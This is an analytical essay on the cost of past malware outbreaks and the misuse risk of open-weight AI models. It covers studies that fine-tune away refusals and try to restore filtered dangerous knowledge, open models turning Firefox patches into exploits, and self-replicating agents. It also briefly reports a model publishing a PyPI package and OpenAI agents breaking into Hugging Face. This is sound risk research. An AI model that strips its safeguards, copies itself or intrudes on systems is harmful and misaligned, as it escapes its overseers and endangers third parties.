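The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per installation. Both laboratories' estimates are well above $53,000, so the evidence before the court probably excluded them or included lower figures for them. The total also cannot be calculated from this range, because nobody knows how many installations had the worm. If there were 500, the total could be anything from $100,000 to $26.5 million. The prosecutors did not need a more precise figure, since the law required them to prove a loss of only $1,000.

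Most of the Morris worm's cost was the time of salaried staff. It added little to their employers' bills but took them away from other work for two or three days, so any estimate of that cost depends on what the other work was worth.

### Ten billion dollars

Steinberg and colleagues attribute the $10 billion damage figure for NotPetya to a White House assessment. They draw heavily on WIRED's 2018 article, for which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed the figure. The White House does not seem to have published the assessment, so outsiders can't tell which victims it covered, whether it included their customers, or how it valued lost sales.

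Repetition has blurred the figure's origin. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, credits it to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The survey also calls NotPetya the "empirical upper bound" on what one such compromise can do, and says people use it as the main anchor for estimates of severe risk. A single event shows only that a loss of its size is possible, so NotPetya does not rule out a larger one.

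Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral student, added up the losses he could trace in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, and reached about half of the official figure:

| Victim | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Merck, from insurance data | $1.7 billion |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion |
| FedEx | $1 billion |
| Ukraine | Up to $560 million |
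| Maersk | $300 million |
| Total | About $4.9 billion |

He assumes that other named victims lost little, because large listed companies would have disclosed a serious loss. That is reasonable for listed companies, but many of the victims were private firms, hospitals and government agencies, which had no duty to disclose one.

The entry for Ukraine is also poorly supported. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces it through an academic's work to a Ukrainian news site, which cited an Associated Press article that he could not find. In that article, Ukraine's finance minister gave 0.5 per cent of GDP as his "boldest assumption", without explaining how he reached it. Johansmeyer thinks the real loss could have been as low as $200 million.

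His own figure for Russia, $245 million, depends heavily on his choices. He took the share of annual revenue that Maersk and Merck lost, between 0.65 and 1 per cent, and applied it to the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Because neither had stopped operating, he kept only a fifth of the result, and he admits that any fraction would seem arbitrary. He then scaled up for the smaller victims. He wanted to show that the damage to Russia was small, and that conclusion would hold even if the figure were tripled, but $245 million is too rough to quote as a measurement.

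The White House also claimed, in February 2018, that NotPetya was the costliest cyberattack in history, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*. Johansmeyer disputes this claim too, putting the damage from Yaha, a worm of 2002 and 2003, at about $20 billion after adjusting for inflation. The damage figures for worms of that period are probably no more reliable than the one for NotPetya.

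### What the companies told investors

Company accounts are the best evidence on NotPetya's damage, because executives can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched filings and more than 4,500 news articles and found eight listed companies outside Russia and Ukraine with usable data. Their reported costs total $1.8 billion. The table compares the costs of four of these companies with what the companies had said by the end of 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and with the highest figures in circulation, one of which comes from Verisk, a company that collects data for insurers.

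| Company | Reported in 2017 | Crosignani and colleagues | Highest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maersk | $200–300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| FedEx | $300 million | $400 million | About $1 billion (Verisk) |
| Merck | $300 million for one quarter, with a similar loss forecast for the next | $670 million | $1.7 billion (Johansmeyer) |
| Mondelez | About $150 million | $180 million | Nearly $190 million (Steinberg and colleagues) |

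The figures mostly rose over time as companies found more costs, and they cover different things. Nuance, which transcribes doctors' dictation, first reported $68 million, and the later figure of $92 million adds $24 million for restoring its systems. Of Mondelez's $180 million, $84 million went on investigating the attack and rebuilding its networks, and the rest was lost sales. Beiersdorf, the German skincare company, said that €35 million of its sales had moved from the second quarter to the third. Adding up only the second quarter's shortfalls would count those delayed sales as damage.

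Companies also have reasons to keep the number down. Crosignani and colleagues found that the victims' share prices fell by about 5 per cent around the time they disclosed the damage. Maersk staff reportedly thought their company's estimate was too low. A high figure can also be useful, because executives can blame a poor quarter on a large one-off loss. If they count the rebuilding of an old network as "attack costs", they can avoid explaining why nobody replaced it earlier.

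### The war exclusions

A company making an insurance claim has a strong reason to count every loss. Merck's property insurers refused to pay for NotPetya, citing a clause that excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The British and American statements blaming Russia's military had strengthened their case. A New Jersey judge ruled against the insurers in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian accounting program and its civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear their appeal.

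Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, in Illinois in October 2018 for more than $100 million, after Zurich invoked a similar clause. They settled in 2022 without disclosing the terms.

No court ruled on how much NotPetya cost in either dispute. The New Jersey judges decided whether the policies applied, not whether $1.4 billion was the right amount. Johansmeyer's $1.7 billion for Merck adds $275 million of cyber insurance to that $1.4 billion, and is about two and a half times the $670 million loss that Crosignani and colleagues give for 2017. Some of the gap may be real, since a policy can cover lost income over a longer period than one year's accounts. But using the lower figures for Merck and FedEx would cut his traceable total from $4.9 billion to about $3.3 billion.

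Asia Insurance Review reported in 2018 that insured losses from NotPetya had reached $3 billion, up from $2.7 billion. Most of the losses fell under policies that neither mentioned nor excluded cyberattacks. The total comes from Property Claim Services, the Verisk unit that Johansmeyer led for seven years, so it does not independently confirm his sum.

### Losses passed on to customers

Maersk's customers could lose money even if their own computers were not infected. Steinberg and colleagues report that the head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers and their companies lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed. Crosignani and colleagues measured the effect on larger companies.

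"Pirates without Borders", a study of NotPetya's effects on supply chains, uses a database of trading relationships between firms to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of eight companies hit by the attack. It then compares each firm's profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms in the same country and industry that had no such link. Its example is two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk, one of the eight companies, and the other with Evergreen. If the first maker's profits fall compared with the second's after June 2017, the attack is a likely reason. The full sample covers 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

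The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets relative to the comparison firms, a drop equal to a quarter of a typical sample firm's profits. The loss fell on customers with few alternative suppliers, while those with five or more suppliers in the affected industry did not lose profits. The study found no clear effect on the victims' suppliers or on their customers' customers. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported.

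The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The comparison firms in Ukraine's neighbours or in America had no reason to suffer at the same time, and the estimate stays between 1.0 and 1.5 per cent under five different sets of controls. However, the margin of error on the 1.3 per cent estimate runs from about 0.1 to 2.5. Converting it into dollars adds uncertainty, because the calculation gives each firm equal weight while the largest quarter of the customers held about 80 per cent of the assets. Applied to all those assets, a fall of 1.3 per cent would come to more than $100 billion. The researchers call their $7.3 billion estimate conservative, and it is far below that figure, but it depends heavily on how much one thinks the largest firms lost.

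*Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported the figure from the first version of the study in July 2020. A revision halved that figure a year later. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, keeps the four-fold ratio.

The researchers think they may have understated the effect, since some firms in the comparison group could have had suppliers that hid their losses. But if Evergreen's customer won orders that Maersk's customer could not fill, the gap between them would overstate what Maersk's customer lost, and the world as a whole would have lost less than either figure suggests.

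The $7.3 billion and the $1.8 billion add up to about $9 billion, which is close to the White House's figure, probably by coincidence. The White House figure came two years before the study, and the study leaves out Ukraine, Russia and every unlisted victim.

### Stuxnet outside its target

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it cost to remove Stuxnet from computers outside Natanz. The officials' claims about centrifuges concern the intended damage. Owners elsewhere had little reason to record the time they spent cleaning computers on which the worm had done nothing visible.

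Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes gives a loose upper limit on Stuxnet's damage. In an article on The Loop, a political science site, he explains that he included only events that cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices and hit more than one company. Only three government operations qualified, and Stuxnet was not one of them. It may be missing because nobody had a figure for it, but $800 million in damage is implausible for a worm that left nearly all infected hosts working. That would average $8,000 for each of the roughly 100,000 hosts that Symantec counted, or $4,000 if Symantec missed half of the infected hosts.

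The clean-up would have cost $1 million at $10 a host, or $10 million at $100. No record shows which is closer. Factories with Siemens equipment must have spent more, since they had to check their controllers as well as their computers, but the number of these factories is also unknown.

### What a figure for LLaMA would need

There is no accepted estimate of the harm from the LLaMA leak. To produce one, a researcher would have to find the fraud, spam and harassment that people carried out with leaked copies of the model, rather than copies Meta had approved, and decide which of these acts would have happened anyway with another tool.

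That last step could change the answer more than all the others. Suppose criminals used leaked copies for 10,000 scams that took $500 each, or $5 million in total. If they would have carried out 95 per cent of those scams anyway, using ChatGPT or a template, the leak added $250,000 in losses. Nobody has measured any of these numbers.

It is also unclear when to stop counting. NotPetya did its damage within hours, although the costs kept adding up for months. People went on building models from LLaMA, and harm done with Vicuna a year later would belong in the total only if Vicuna would not have existed without the leak. A researcher would have to weigh the harms against the benefits, which include experiments by people Meta would never have approved and are at least as hard to price.

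### What the totals leave out

Invoices, overtime and missed sales leave records, but prevented harm does not. The Morris worm pushed sites to fix flaws that, as GAO's experts had warned, a more destructive program could have used, and nobody subtracts the value of those repairs from the worm's cost. Maersk's new network replaced one that its managers had wanted to redesign, so part of the company's bill was spending it had put off.

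Some harm is also never measured in money. Merck had to borrow vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, from the US government's emergency stockpile, and its accounts would not show any effect on patients.

All of the totals also depend on an assumption about what would have happened without the release, usually that things would have continued as they were the day before. For NotPetya that is fairly safe over a few weeks, because the companies were trading normally until 27 June. It is less safe over a year, because the same unpatched computers were open to anyone else with EternalBlue, and a different attack might have hit some of them that autumn. For LLaMA the assumption fails within months, because stronger models had become free to download by then.

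### Whether the four cases can be ranked

NotPetya cost the most of the three malicious programs, despite the doubts about the $10 billion estimate. Eight companies reported a total of $1.8 billion in damage. The highest estimate for the Morris worm, $10 million, would be about $20 million in 2017 prices.

It is unclear whether Stuxnet or the Morris worm cost more. Stuxnet reached many more hosts, but the Morris worm stopped the machines it infected, and Stuxnet's clean-up cost could plausibly fall anywhere within the Morris range or above it. Including the centrifuges would raise Stuxnet's total, if damage that its makers intended should count.

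The LLaMA leak can't be ranked with the others by damage. It may have added almost no harm, but small frauds could have gone unnoticed, and a few tens of millions of dollars in such frauds would put it above the Morris worm.

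## Experiments on open-weight models

LLaMA's modest ability probably did more than Meta's takedown notices to limit the harm from the 2023 leak, so a stronger model may do more harm once its weights are public. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in the month LLaMA leaked, and the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Kimi K2.6 about 152. Anyone can now download a model far more capable than GPT-4 was at launch, and Moonshot has no more power to recall it than Meta had to recall LLaMA.

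The harm from a model depends on what it lets people do that they could not do before, and on what other obstacles they face, so a higher score does not by itself mean more harm.

### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst identifies a threat and the people behind it, assesses how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, considers how easily new defences could counter the added threat, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The paper's contributors included people from Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla and Meta, which all had some stake in openness, but the procedure does not favour either side.

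They reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. For finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had other automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models.

Open image models have been judged to pose a considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without consent. Users had fine-tuned the models to depict particular people, which made this abuse much easier for non-experts than it was with photo editing, and there were known victims. The models could run on a laptop, so withdrawing them was not feasible. They were weak by the standards of 2026, so a model does not need to be very capable to do harm that cannot be stopped by recalling it.

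Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one covered all six steps. They said the other six had not shown that open models added to the risk, but that this did not make those studies wrong.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order had required the Department of Commerce to report on the same question. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

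Both documents date from 2024, when open models were much weaker than they are now. The main criticism since then concerns the baseline. If each new open model is 5 per cent more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, every release looks harmless by comparison, but after 15 releases the best open model is about twice as useful. For this reason, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study of the company's own release, that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

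### How far open models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so a given gap in points does not always correspond to the same number of months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking skills alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In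 attacks on simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, it matched a closed model from November 2025.

Breaking through one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a newer closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI did little to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

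The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits.

The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its reports on the subject.

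| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Open models behind by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

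The table does not show that the gap is growing, because the tests differ. The true gap may also be larger than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers can train a model on questions like those in a published test. The post also mentions that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

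Even a doubled gap would only be a delay. Microsoft released its patch more than three months before NotPetya arrived, but many Windows systems still lacked it.

### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a lasting protection must be one that the person holding the file cannot easily remove. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training text. A model that never learned a fact cannot output it, even if it no longer refuses anything. Every copy would have this protection, as every copy of Stuxnet had its stop date, and nobody could turn it off by changing one value.

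In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, whose director, Stella Biderman, had the original idea. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the smallest LLaMA, and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for words associated with dangerous biology and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then decided which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set.

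The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to real weapons. A model that knows no biology can get 46 per cent right by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also wrote a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

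O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing material back to the models, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this, whereas earlier protections, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text with no biology in it undid the protections added after training but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

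This is the best result of its kind, but the attack was small. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took around 17 hours on two processors. The researchers concede that anyone who could run it could run it for longer at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, since producing the WMDP questions and documents had cost more than $200,000.

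The filtered models still answered well when the question included a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding a protection that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but none of the protections the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. This failure may matter less in practice than in the test, because a person who already has the right paper gains less from the model.

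It is uncertain how far the result extends. The models were small and deliberately weak, trained only until the unfiltered one got half of the original questions right. The method also seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking is probably closer to a general tendency, because skill at breaking into software overlaps with skill at writing it, and a filter that removed one would probably damage the other.

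Later work has not settled these questions. *Deep Ignorance* left larger models for future research, and the title of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that much is still unsolved. In July 2026 AISI wrote that no current approach guaranteed safety, though several together could reduce the risk. The leading open models seem to have little protection against misuse for hacking. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

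### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make them. Most developers had reported only how often their released models refused harmful requests.

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They took the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, removed its refusals and trained it further with OpenAI's own methods. One version specialised in biology and could search the web. Another was trained on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

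They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and below it on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1.

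The hacking version barely improved. It scored below o3 on competition puzzles, and on simulated networks every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave hints. Most failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries to reach 75 per cent on the professional-level puzzles. That many tries is feasible for someone searching public code in private but would probably expose anyone attacking a live system.

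OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the original weights but not the altered ones.

The company judging whether the model was safe to release also wanted to release it, but some of the evidence is independent of its judgement. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, below two Chinese models that were already free to download, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers also did not give the other open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, which would tend to overstate how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

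The study is weaker as an estimate of the worst case. Its training sets were small, its tools were basic and most of its tests used harmless stand-ins. It also could not anticipate better methods that someone might later apply to the same file. OpenAI had removed or reduced some biology text before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same filtering. Halving several datasets evidently had much less effect than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

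OpenAI's finding that the model was safe depended on gpt-oss performing below a closed model from April 2025. Epoch AI's index now ranks several downloadable models above that closed model.

### Novices in a laboratory

Tests on a computer cannot show whether a model helps a person do something with their hands. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the Internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the Internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off, so the first group's access was similar to that of someone with an unprotected open model.

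The participants worked alone for eight weeks, using harmless materials, on tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which supplies to choose. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference of one person is far too small to show that AI made things worse. With AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

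The models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People may learn what healthy cells look like, or how to handle equipment without contaminating it, more easily from a video than from text.

The main result leaves open whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling, but probably rules out a larger effect.

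The trial is the best evidence so far that hands-on skill limits misuse, at least for beginners. It is less informative about people with training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The participants had a stocked laboratory and a list of supplies, and they did the tasks separately, so the trial does not show what a novice could do without that help, whether or not they used AI.

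Hong and colleagues say their results should not serve as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving. GPT-5, the strongest closed model they tested, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed that score in April 2026. The index measures general ability, so this does not prove that Kimi K2.6 is as good at biology, but someone using a downloaded model is unlikely to be far behind the study's 2025 participants.

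### Models that copy themselves

An AI agent would spread like a worm, without a person copying the file, if it could find suitable computers, install its own weights on them and start new copies. If the weights were already public, it would not have to steal them.

Such an agent would need to do long stretches of computer work without help. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models up to 2025 completed software tasks that take a person an hour in more than 40 per cent of attempts, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. Later models are stronger. This does not measure self-replication, for which a model would also have to pay for computers or break into them, and avoid notice while doing so. Claude Mythos 5 did a small part of this when it opened an account on PyPI and published a package there, but the package did not contain the model.

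A model's success at separate skills can make the whole task look easier than it is. If copying took five steps and a model succeeded at each 80 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in only about a third of attempts. This is limited reassurance with an open model, because its holder can start as many attempts as they can pay for.

### The case that capability will stop being a limit

The strongest argument is that closed models keep improving, open models reach the same level some months later, and nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. This holds even if no single release is dangerous. AISI reported that in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. If the lag had stayed the same as before, open models would have matched these two between August and November.

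AISI warned that its measurements did not predict this, and Kimi K3's results suggest that the jump was hard to repeat. But a longer delay changes only the date. The argument fails only if developers of strong models stop publishing their weights, which they can do at any time, as Meta showed by moving towards its own services. It is not enough for one company to stop if another publishes the weights of a similar model.

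The argument is strongest for hacking, because an attacker needs only a computer and has no laboratory work to slow them down. The models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also achieved less.

Models may also weaken patching, the defence that did most to end the earlier outbreaks. An attacker can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public source code before the updated browser reaches users. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, each for roughly $1,000. The attacks needed one click from the victim. No attacker is known to have used this method on real users, and Firefox's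 developers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and releasing the update. But companies that take months to install updates would give an attacker far more time than Firefox does.

### The case for the defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and they usually get the better ones first. They also have advantages that do not depend on the model. The owner of a system can read all of its code and test it thousands of times, while an intruder has to work from outside and risks discovery with each failed attempt. A fix for a flaw protects every computer that installs it, whichever model an attacker later uses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a rise in reported software flaws in June, as one would expect if defenders were finding more of them, although attackers can read many of the same reports.

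Open models can be part of this defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company can run such a model on its own machines, so it does not have to share details of an attack, and no supplier can switch the model off. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

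Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called that overstated in the same article, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Kapoor and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their own reasoning in 2024, because their low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would keep their better tools and spend the money to use them.

The disagreement is mostly about how quickly people install fixes, and less about who has the better model. Many owners were slow to patch against Code Red and Conficker, and finding flaws faster does not help such owners unless something also installs the fixes for them. Automatic updates already do this for browsers and phones, and AI could do more of it, but the experiments so far have measured how well models attack, not how much sooner hospitals patch with their help.

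Software can be updated automatically, but vaccines and outbreak monitoring take years to build, which is why Wallace and colleagues call for more spending on them before open models reach the High level. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that, until then, the laboratory work itself holds beginners back, while people who already have laboratory skills face one fewer obstacle.
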